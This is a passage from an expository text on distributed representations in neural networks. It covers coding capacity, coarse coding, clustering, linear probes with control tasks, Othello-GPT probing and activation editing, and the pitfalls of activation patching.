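$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is a full bit if the unit is on half the time, but only 0.29 bits if it is on one time in twenty, as in a local code for twenty equally common items.

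A network can rarely use all of these patterns. If it holds two items at once on the same units, their patterns can merge, as scales and fins merged into legs in the animal code. In the five-unit code, the merged pattern may have ten units on, which can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways.

Noise causes a similar problem. If all the patterns are in use and one unit has the wrong value, the result is another item's pattern, so the error can't be detected. To make any single error correctable, a designer has to reserve each item's pattern and the twenty patterns that differ from it in one unit. Each item then takes 21 patterns, so at most 49,932 items fit.

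A designer might also want the patterns to be nearly separate, so that learning about one item hardly affects the others. If no two five-unit patterns may share more than one unit, each unit can belong to at most four patterns. This is because each pattern containing that unit needs four other units that the rest of those patterns don't use, and only nineteen others are available. Twenty units in four patterns each provide 80 places, and each pattern fills five, so there can be at most 16 patterns. A local code can represent 20 items with the same units, one for each unit.

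| Rule for twenty on-off units | Most items they can represent |
|---|---|
| One unit on | 20 |
| Exactly five units on | 15,504 |
| Any pattern | 1,048,576 |
| Any pattern, with every single error correctable | no more than 49,932 |
| Five units on, no two patterns sharing more than one | 16 |

*Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000) likewise argues that a local code is very efficient for detecting a feature in noisy data, and that distributed codes are more versatile but need more neurons to detect it as well.

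Capacity falls further when the network stores patterns in its weights so that it can restore them from a partial cue. LibreTexts gives the example of the Hopfield network, which stores memories as stable patterns. With $N$ units it can hold about $0.18N$ distinct memories, so a thousand units hold roughly 180 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns.

### Locating a point with broad units

Surprisingly, the 1986 chapter shows that units that respond to a wide range of inputs can together locate a point more accurately than the same number of units that respond to a narrow range. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding.

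Suppose a network must represent the position of a dot on a square sheet. A local code divides the sheet into small squares, say 30 by 30, and gives each one a unit, which takes 900 units. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* describes an alternative that covers the sheet with three overlapping arrays of larger cells. If each cell is three small squares wide, an array needs about 100 cells. The arrays are shifted diagonally by one small square relative to each other, so every border between small squares is a border in one of the arrays. The dot always activates one cell in each array, and these three cells overlap in only one small square. This code needs about 300 units instead of 900.

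The chapter derives a general relation for circular zones of radius $r$ with randomly scattered centres. It measures accuracy by how many times the code changes as the dot moves a standard distance in a straight line. The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, and the line passes through every zone whose centre is within $r$ of it. On a flat sheet, those centres lie in a strip of width $2r$, so their number is proportional to both $r$ and the number of zones, $n$.

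Suppose 100 zones of radius 5 cm are spread over a sheet one metre square, and a dot moves straight across it. The dot passes through the zones whose centres lie within 5 cm of its path, a strip 10 cm wide that contains about ten centres. It crosses two borders for each zone, so the code changes about 20 times. With a radius of 20 cm, the strip contains about 40 centres and the code changes about 80 times (ignoring the edges of the sheet). Making each unit's zone four times as wide therefore makes the code four times as accurate.

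Many features need more than two numbers to describe them. In a space of $k$ dimensions, the strip becomes a tube whose cross-section has $k-1$ dimensions, so the accuracy $a$ follows

$$a \propto n\,r^{\,k-1}$$

The chapter's example is an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to specify. Doubling the radius of the zones makes the code 32 (2⁵) times as accurate, which matches the relation. In one dimension the exponent is zero, so broader zones don't make the code more accurate, as Hinton points out in his lecture.

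The relation breaks down when the zones are nearly as large as the whole space, but problems usually arise with smaller zones, when several dots appear together. If two dots fall inside the same zones, you can't tell from the active units where each one is, or even that there are two. Coarse coding therefore increases accuracy (how little a dot has to move to change the code) but reduces resolution (how close two dots can be and still be told apart). As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues recommend zones about as wide as the distance between dots that are present at the same time. If there are so many dots that about half the units in a local code would be on, broader zones can only make the code worse.

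The rest of the network must also be able to use the code. If each active unit adds its own effect to the output, neighbouring dots will have similar effects because they share most of their units. This works if the right response to a dot is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours, which is true of reaching for the dot but not of classifying it by which side of a border it is on.

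Coarse coding also shows why reading units one at a time can mislead. Neurons in the visual cortex that respond to complex features often respond to them over a large area of the visual field. Hinton and colleagues point out that a system would need large, overlapping areas like these to locate a feature precisely, although researchers often take them to mean that the brain is starting to ignore position. A recording from one neuron can't distinguish these explanations, because the precise position is encoded in the combination of active neurons.

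### Telling items apart is not enough

Hinton and colleagues apply the same idea to things that don't lie in a space, such as words, by replacing each zone with a set of items. They illustrate how hard it is to choose good sets with a tiny language of three-letter strings. The first letter is *w* or *l*, the second is *i* or *e*, and the third is *g* or *f*. Only *wig* and *leg* are words.

Suppose a network has a unit for each letter in each position, and a decision unit that should turn on for words and stay off for other strings. Every string produces a different pattern, but no set of weights from the letter units to the decision unit will work. The words *wig* and *leg* together contain the same letters in the same positions as the nonwords *weg* and *lig*, so the two pairs give the decision unit the same combined input. If both words put it above its threshold, at least one of the nonwords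 must too. Adding units for the letter pairs *wi* and *le* solves the problem, so the network needs units for combinations of letters but not for whole words. An observer could identify any of the strings from the original pattern, even though the decision unit could not use that pattern to recognize words.

The link between spelling and meaning looks even worse for distributed codes, because words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings. Hinton and colleagues imagine a middle layer in which each unit responds to a whole set of words, such as all those that begin in a certain way. The unit supports every element of meaning that belongs to any word in its set, and an element comes on only if all the active middle units support it. The elements of the correct meaning always come on. Let $p$ be the proportion of words that have some other element in their meanings, $w$ the number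 of words in each set and $u$ the number of middle units that each word activates. One middle unit fails to support the wrong element only if none of the other $w-1$ words in its set has it, which has probability $(1-p)^{w-1}$. The probability that all $u$ units support it is therefore

$$f=\left(1-(1-p)^{w-1}\right)^{u}$$

Suppose each middle unit responds to a set of 20 words and each word activates ten units. The network then needs only half as many middle units as words. For an element of meaning that belongs to 1% of words, the probability of error is about one in 40 million. For an element that belongs to 20% of words, it is 86%. So each unit can respond to many words without their meanings getting mixed up, provided that each element of meaning is rare.

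### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

Overlap also affects what a network learns. A person who finds out that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Hinton and colleagues explain that a distributed network generalizes in this way automatically, because learning the fact changes the weights from the units in the chimpanzee pattern, and many of those units are also in the gorilla pattern.

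A small invented example shows the mechanism. Each ape has five active units, three that all apes share and two of its own, and every active unit has a connection to a unit for *likes onions*. All the weights start at zero. To learn that chimpanzees like onions, the network adds 0.2 to each of the five weights, so chimpanzees now score 1. Gorillas score 0.6 through the three shared units. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, it has to correct the shared weights. Going over all three facts repeatedly, and always changing the active weights by equal amounts, it arrives at these scores:

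| What the network has learned | Chimpanzees | Gorillas | Gibbons and orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees like onions | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chimpanzees do, gibbons and orangutans don't | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |

The network never learned anything about gorillas directly. Their score falls when the network learns that the other apes dislike onions, but it stays above zero, which matches the chapter's prediction for a person's estimate. Most of the knowledge is now in the weights from the two units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. In a local code, the new fact would change only the weights from the chimpanzee unit. Gorillas would stay at zero unless the designer added another mechanism, such as spreading activation between units for similar animals.

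The same spread is harmful when a fact is unrelated to what the items have in common. If the network learns one ape's name, the shared units will start to activate that name for the other apes. Hinton and colleagues call this interference, and it differs from generalization only in that the result is unwanted. A designer can prevent it by using orthogonal patterns (at right angles to each other in activation space), but this also prevents generalization and loses the extra capacity. Twenty units allow only twenty such patterns.

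*Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023) argues that two advantages often credited to distributed codes, generalization and high capacity, come from different kinds of code and compete with each other. To represent every combination of four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 units, one for each coloured shape. A featural code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and anything the network learns about red applies to all red shapes. A dense code needs only four on-off units, because they have 16 possible patterns, but the patterns for red squares and red circles need not have anything in common.

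The trade-off follows from counting. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, and $m$ on-off units have only $2^m$, so $n$ can't be larger than $m$. The units can represent up to $2^m$ items only if no two items ever occur together. Real features fall between these cases because most are absent most of the time, so a layer has some room to hold more features than it has units. Olah presents the argument as an informal note and doesn't claim it is new, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. An observer who knows only that a network is "distributed" therefore can't tell whether to expect parts that he can read separately.

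### A network that found its own features

In the ape example, the similar patterns were there from the start. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested whether a network could find suitable patterns by itself. He used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Twelve relationship words, such as *father*, *wife* and *aunt*, gave 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to output the second person, or every correct person if there were several.

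The input was a local code, with one unit for each of 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships. All pairs of people were therefore equally similar at the input, and a person's unit indicated neither nationality nor age. The 24 person units fed a group of six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each person. Because the first hidden group had only six units for 24 people, the network couldn't copy the local code there.

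Hinton trained the network by backpropagation on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and held back the other four as a test. He did this twice, starting from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. Eight test answers are very few, but the test was hard to pass by simple association. During training, the first person in each test question had appeared with other people but never with the right answer, so a method that tracked which people go together would have favored other answers.

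Hinton inferred what the hidden units encoded from their weights from the input units for the 24 people. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The other units mostly ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the corresponding Italian, and the network could apply what it learned about one family to the other. In the test, the network also tended slightly to activate the corresponding person in the wrong family.

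None of the six person units encoded sex, although it is an obvious feature to look for. Hinton suggests that it wasn't useful for the task, because each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always female. One of the six relationship units encoded the sex of the answer. Encoding the first person's sex would have been more useful if the list of relationships had included *spouse*.

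Training therefore turned arbitrary labels into a partly featural code. The code is distributed with respect to people, since Colin is a pattern over six units, and close to local with respect to nationality. Units like these let the network store rules that apply to many facts at once. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, the second person must also be old. Plaut and McClelland recall that most runs produced less tidy units, which suggests that the published weights were unusually easy to read.

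Hinton proposes listing the people who activate a unit instead of saying that the unit means *old*. Each unit then corresponds to a way of dividing everyone into two groups. This avoids arguments about whether the network understands age, but it doesn't settle the unit's content. In these conventional families, husbands and wives belong to the same generation, so "old" and "first generation" pick out the same people, and the weights can't show which of the two the unit represents.

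### What "distributed" has meant

In his doctoral dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder complained that nobody had given a general and systematic account of what distribution is, although researchers claimed to find it in many places. He separated several properties that often occur together.

The weakest sense of "distributed" is "extended", meaning that each item is represented by many units. This protects the network against damage, because losing one unit doesn't destroy an item. But according to LibreTexts' summary of van Gelder's analysis, mental images are also supposed to be spread over many neurons, and researchers who believe in them don't usually call them distributed. Coarse coding adds the condition that each unit responds to a broad range of items and that these ranges overlap. This doesn't set connectionist networks apart either, because a Venn diagram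 also locates an item by overlapping regions.

His encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, also lists equipotentiality, a term from brain research for cases in which any sufficiently large part of a system can do what the whole does. The usual example is a hologram, because a fragment of the plate still shows the entire scene, though less sharply.

Van Gelder argued that a representation is distributed when its storage is shared, meaning that the same units or weights represent several items. He called this superposition, a word that interpretability researchers now use mainly for fitting extra features into a layer. Shared storage comes in degrees, because a given unit or weight can help represent a few items or thousands. *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) also treats superposition as what distinguishes distributed networks.

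Spreading an item over many units does little by itself to hide content. If each item had its own block of fifty units, an observer could read the blocks as easily as single units. Equipotentiality may even help, since the observer could sample any part of the network, though they would learn very little by removing a part. Shared storage makes content hard to read. If learning one fact adds 0.3 to a weight and learning another subtracts 0.1, the network keeps only the total of 0.2, which countless other pairs of changes would also have given. If each layer of the family-tree network is fully connected to the next, the network stores its 100 facts in 576 shared weights, and no group of weights holds just the fact about Colin's aunt.

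Shared storage has observable effects. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 20 middle units to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing a middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable instead of wiping out one. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. The chapter compares these errors to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, in which a patient shown PEACH may say APRICOT. The comparison is loose because the network's meanings were random, unlike the related meanings of the words a patient confuses.

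In another test, Hinton and colleagues added random noise to the weights, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on most of the words. The network also got much better at the words left out of retraining, although they were unrelated to the retrained words. Every weight had helped store every word, so removing the noise for some words removed it for the rest. A network with separate units for each word would not have recovered this way, and Hinton and colleagues regard the effect as a signature of distributed representation.

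Damaging a network can also show how much its units share their functions. LibreTexts describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), who trained a network on a logic problem, interpreted its 16 hidden units and then removed them one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the resulting failure.

Activations can still be readable when facts share weights. Hinton's family-tree network stored all its facts in the same weights, yet he found units for nationality and generation. In a dense code, individual units have no such meanings, so researchers train classifiers on whole patterns to learn what they stand for.

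## How is a distributed pattern read, and what shows that the reading is right?

An observer can learn something about a distributed code by comparing whole patterns, without giving any unit a meaning. If a network has nearly the same pattern for two words, it will treat them similarly, and the observer can look for what the words have in common.

### Grouping patterns by similarity

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used this method on a network he trained to predict the next word. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a 29-word vocabulary, and Elman joined them into one stream of about 27,500 words. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input made *cat* more like *mouse* than like *smash*. The network had 150 hidden units and received a copy of their previous activations as an extra input, so the hidden units'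 pattern for a word also depended on the words before it.

After six passes through the stream, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden activations at every word. He averaged the activations over all occurrences of each word, which gave 29 vectors, and applied hierarchical clustering to them. The usual procedure starts with each vector in its own group and keeps joining the two closest groups until only one is left, and the order of the joins forms a tree.

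Nouns and verbs formed separate branches. The verbs split by whether they required, allowed or ruled out an object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, with humans apart from animals and large animals apart from small ones. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and foods formed their own groups. The network learned only from the order of the words, without access to what they refer to, which Elman quotes McClelland as comparing to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

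Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging the patterns is risky. Words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words, and the hidden pattern depends on what came before, so the averages for two such words could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman then clustered all the individual patterns, and every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch. This supports the findings for the 29 individual words, but shared contexts could still make an untrained network's patterns cluster into nouns and verbs. Clustering the patterns of an untrained copy would have tested this more directly.

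In another test, Elman replaced *man* with *zog*, a word the network had never seen, and ran 10,000 new sentences through the network without further training. In the resulting tree, *zog* appeared where *man* had been. The network had learned nothing about *zog*, so this position must have come from the neighbouring words. Elman compares this to the way people guess the meaning of a new word. But the tree doesn't show whether the network predicted suitable verbs after *zog*, which would be evidence that it used the category.

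Tidy clusters in a network's hidden patterns may reflect information that the network never uses, and a network without them may still have mastered its task. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained networks of Elman's type on strings from a small artificial grammar, which one can draw as nodes joined by arrows. When a network had as few hidden units as possible, its hidden patterns came to correspond to the nodes, but a network could recognize the strings perfectly without this correspondence. According to Elman, their networks also encoded the path by which they had reached a node, although the task didn't require it.

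In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) criticized clustering for giving only an indirect picture of the activation space and for hiding how patterns change from word to word. He trained a new network on sentences with relative clauses and followed its hidden pattern along principal components. One component distinguished "boy who boys chase chases boy" from "boys who boys chase chase boy". The paths for the two sentences stayed apart during "who boys chase", which both share, and came together at the main verb, after which predicting the next words no longer required information about whether the subject was plural. The timing suggests that the network used this information to predict the verb, though Elman only observed the activations and didn't change them.

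### Linear probes

A probe starts with a property that the observer chooses. The observer labels many inputs for that property and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the network's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether layers encoded syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. Researchers have since built probes for many other properties, including whether a statement is true.

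The most common kind is linear. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$p(\text{class}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Here $A$ has one row of weights for each class, and $b$ has one constant for each. Together they give each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ but not the network. With two classes, the probe is equivalent to a single weighted sum and a threshold.

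Suppose two hidden units have these activations for six of Elman's words (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 2 minus unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| dragon | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| book | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| glass | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| cookie | 8 | 7 | −1 |

A threshold on either unit 1 or unit 2 alone sorts at most four of the six words correctly into animate and inanimate. A probe that weights unit 1 by −1 and unit 2 by 1 sorts all six correctly. Doubling the weights to −2 and 2 leaves the sorting unchanged but moves the probe's probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The score for *man* is then 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that it is animate.

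Clustering would not reveal animacy in this example. The distance between *man* and *book* is 1.4, while the distance between *man* and *cat* is 4.2, so the tree would pair *man* with *book*, *cat* with *glass* and *dragon* with *cookie*. Animacy contributes much less to the distances than whatever makes these pairs similar. A probe can find a property like this, but only if the observer thinks to look for it.

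### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe may score well because the network encodes the property, or because the probe has learned to infer the property from other information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could learn to label the pattern for "walk" as a *verb*, even if the network encodes which word it is but nothing about grammar.

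Hewitt and Liang's answer is to train a second probe on a control task. For parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 possible labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might be an adjective in every sentence. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to memorize them word by word. The selectivity of a probe (unrelated to the selectivity of a unit) is then

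$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}$$

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but much better at memorizing. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, didn't help, but a smaller hidden layer did. Less training data also helped, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. On another task, finding the word that each word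 depends on grammatically, a large nonlinear probe did slightly worse on the real labels (92.3%) than on the random ones (93.0%).

Control tasks can also change which layer seems to encode a property best. The linear probe's accuracy fell slightly from ELMo's first layer to its second, from 97.2% to 96.6%, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which helps a probe that memorizes.

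*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that their control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested their assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialized network instead of a trained one, so it also depends on the activations.

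Selectivity thus depends on both the probe and the activations. When it is low, the probe's accuracy alone can't show whether the network encodes the property, because the probe could have memorized the labels or read them from the activations.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested networks trained to keep track of parity, or whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences stayed at 50%. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used random answer letters to test five versions of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer, but under 10 points at the position where it feeds a hidden state back into itself. The paper concludes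 that the feedback position carries no structure specific to the answer, although a low positive score means there could be a little.

### A board inside a network

A control task can show that a probe reads something the network encodes, but the network may not use it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tests for this use by editing the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

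The researchers chose the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, is a small language model with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It is given a game only as a list of moves, such as E3 or D6, and predicts the next move. It isn't given the rules, a picture of the board or information about which squares are neighbours.

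Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The copy trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained a further copy without any of the games that open with C5, which removes about a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal moves just 0.02% of the time.

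They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7% on the copy trained on random games, but only to about 25% on the untrained network. This comparison works much like a control task, because a probe that could calculate the board from a list of moves should have managed it on the untrained network too.

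To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations in the middle of a game. They chose a new state for one square, such as black instead of white on E6. Then they adjusted the activations at the latest move, step by step, until the probe's output matched the new board. They ran the next layer, adjusted its activations in the same way and continued to the last layer, because later layers can still draw on earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour, and only further edits made the change last.

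A change to one disc usually changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues took the network's $N$ top-rated moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong choice counts as two errors. Over 1,000 test cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it, or about one wrong choice in every 17 cases. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in the network's training data, so these cases are especially good evidence that it computes moves from the board.

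### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was fundamentally nonlinear. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly. They changed only the labels, classifying each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours") instead of as black or white.

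| Probe on Othello-GPT | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The reason is that colour depends on a combination of two facts:

| Player to move | The disc is | So its colour is |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| White | yours | black |
| Black | yours | white |
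| White | mine | white |

A linear probe can only add a score for whose turn it is to a score for whose disc it is. The two rows for black discs include each player's turn once and *mine* and *yours* once each, as do the two rows for white discs. Both pairs of rows therefore have the same total score, so no threshold can separate black from white. Hinton and colleagues' letter units couldn't separate *wig* and *leg* from *weg* and *lig* for the same reason. A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts, so it recovers the colours.

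Recognizing empty squares could explain even the 75%. About 53% of squares are empty on average in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time.

The new reading also made editing much simpler. To make the network treat a disc as mine, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for *mine* to the activations at each layer:

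$$x' = x+\alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. They also tried erasing a disc by adding the direction for *empty*. In another experiment, they looked for a direction that marks the discs captured by the latest move, and subtracted it to undo the capture.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
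| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo the capture of a disc | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Later work found similar representations in smaller networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a single-layer model plays legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes work about as well on its first layer as on the first layer of an eight-layer model.

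Before concluding that a property isn't linearly encoded, an observer has to check whether the same facts can be described in terms of a property that is. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics. The gravitational force between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them. If a network calculated this force and had a unit with an activation of 9 for objects three metres apart and 16 for objects four metres apart, the unit would represent distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. Nothing about the unit itself makes either description the right one.

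In Othello there is at least independent evidence for the labels *mine* and *yours*. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. This suggests that the network tracks the game in these terms, and that the labels do more than make probing easier.

However, the network's internal board doesn't explain all of its moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the research as showing that the network updates this board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about move 30, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. When they edited the internal board in late positions, the moves still changed as expected,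 with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network therefore seems to use the board together with some shortcut.

### When a pattern counts as a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

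The representation of square E6 in Othello-GPT does well on these conditions. A linear probe reads the state of the squares from the network's activations with 99.6% accuracy, which is good evidence that the activations carry this information. Editing the activations changes the network's moves in the way that the rules of Othello require, which is good evidence that the network uses the information. When researchers edit E6 from white to black, the network chooses its moves as if a black disc were there. Its activations are then wrong about E6, because the game it was given put a white disc there.

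But the researchers caused that error by editing, and an error that arose without editing would be more convincing. To find one, a researcher could check which moves the network makes in positions where the probe decodes the board incorrectly. If the moves are illegal on the real board but legal on the decoded one, the network has misrepresented the board. If they are legal on the real board, the error is probably in the probe.

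Even a representation that meets all three conditions may have more than one possible content, as in the earlier example of cats and cat-shaped things. The network has received only lists of moves, never discs or squares. The direction for E6 may represent a disc, or only how E6 affects which moves can come next. In this game the two always go together, so neither probing nor editing can distinguish them.

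### Interventions that mislead

Researchers often intervene by activation patching. They run a network on two inputs and replace some of the activations from one run with those from the other. If the output changes to match the other run's output, the replaced part seems to carry whatever distinguishes the two inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this inference can fail when researchers replace only the activations' component along one direction.

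Suppose a network has two units. Unit 1 is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but its outgoing weight is zero, so nothing later in the network uses it. Unit 2 has an outgoing weight of 2, but its activation is zero for every input. Neither unit helps the network choose a verb. The plural pattern (1, 0) has a component of (0.5, 0.5) along the diagonal, the direction in which both units increase equally. The singular pattern (−1, 0) has a component of (−0.5, −0.5) along it. Replacing the plural component with the singular one gives (1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1).

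| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Singular subject | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural subject, patched along the diagonal | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Plural subject, with both units patched | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal distinguishes singular from plural perfectly, and patching along it changes the output, so it would pass tests of both information and use. But the information comes entirely from unit 1 and the effect entirely from unit 2, which the patch pushes to a value it never normally takes. Makelov and his co-authors call such an unused route a dormant pathway. The last row of the table suggests a check. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole set of units has none, the direction probably isn't how the network normally does the task.

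A dormant pathway can't easily explain the Othello edits, because it would have to produce the correct set of legal moves for many different squares and boards, including boards that can't arise in a real game. Some attention heads also follow only one player's moves, which shows that the network uses the distinction between the players even when nobody is editing it. Still, we can't tell from the error counts alone whether the network normally uses every part of the added direction.

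Interventions can also miss a representation that the network uses. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing one direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information along it. The network may hold the same information along another direction, just as an image network with two cat units may not need both. If removing the direction doesn't change the network's behaviour, a researcher can train a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still reads the property, the information is still there, and the unchanged behaviour doesn't show whether the network needs it.

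Joshi and colleagues note that a linear probe can be very accurate even when adding its direction to the model's activations doesn't reliably change what the model does. The direction may predict the behaviour without producing it, as with the layer in their refusal example.

### Probes outside their training data

Researchers usually test a probe on unseen examples, but they often take these from the same collection as the training examples, which can give false confidence. For example, suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to recognize black discs in Othello, but uses only positions in which it is black's turn. In these positions, *black* and *mine* mean the same thing, so the probe can learn the direction for *mine*. It should then be about 99% accurate on new games when it is black's turn. When it is white's turn, the probe will call every white disc black and every black disc white.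 If it still recognizes empty squares, and about half the board is empty, its overall accuracy will fall to about 50%.

A control task wouldn't reveal this problem, because the probe is reading something the network encodes, and the researcher has just given it the wrong name. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar limit for language models, where researchers can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in their data. Partial overlap is harder to notice. If topic predicts sentiment in 90% of the training texts, a probe that reads only the topic will be 90% accurate on the training set, but 50% accurate on texts where positive and negative sentiment are equally common in every topic.

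One remedy is to look for a likely shortcut and control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that distinguish successful from failed hidden states in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Success is more common at some positions in the reasoning than at others, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled successful.

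The paper measures the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These large margins show that the probes read more than position. But this control removes only the shortcut that the researchers thought of. The probes could still be relying on something else the questions share, such as their difficulty, and testing them on a different kind of question could expose that.

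When accuracy falls on new data, the cause may be the network or the probe. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate late in the game, and they couldn't tell whether the network had stopped computing the whole board or was computing it poorly. A third possibility is that the network encodes late positions along slightly different directions. Training a new probe only on late positions would help to decide. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the network still encodes the board, but along different directions.

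## How can a layer hold more features than it has units?

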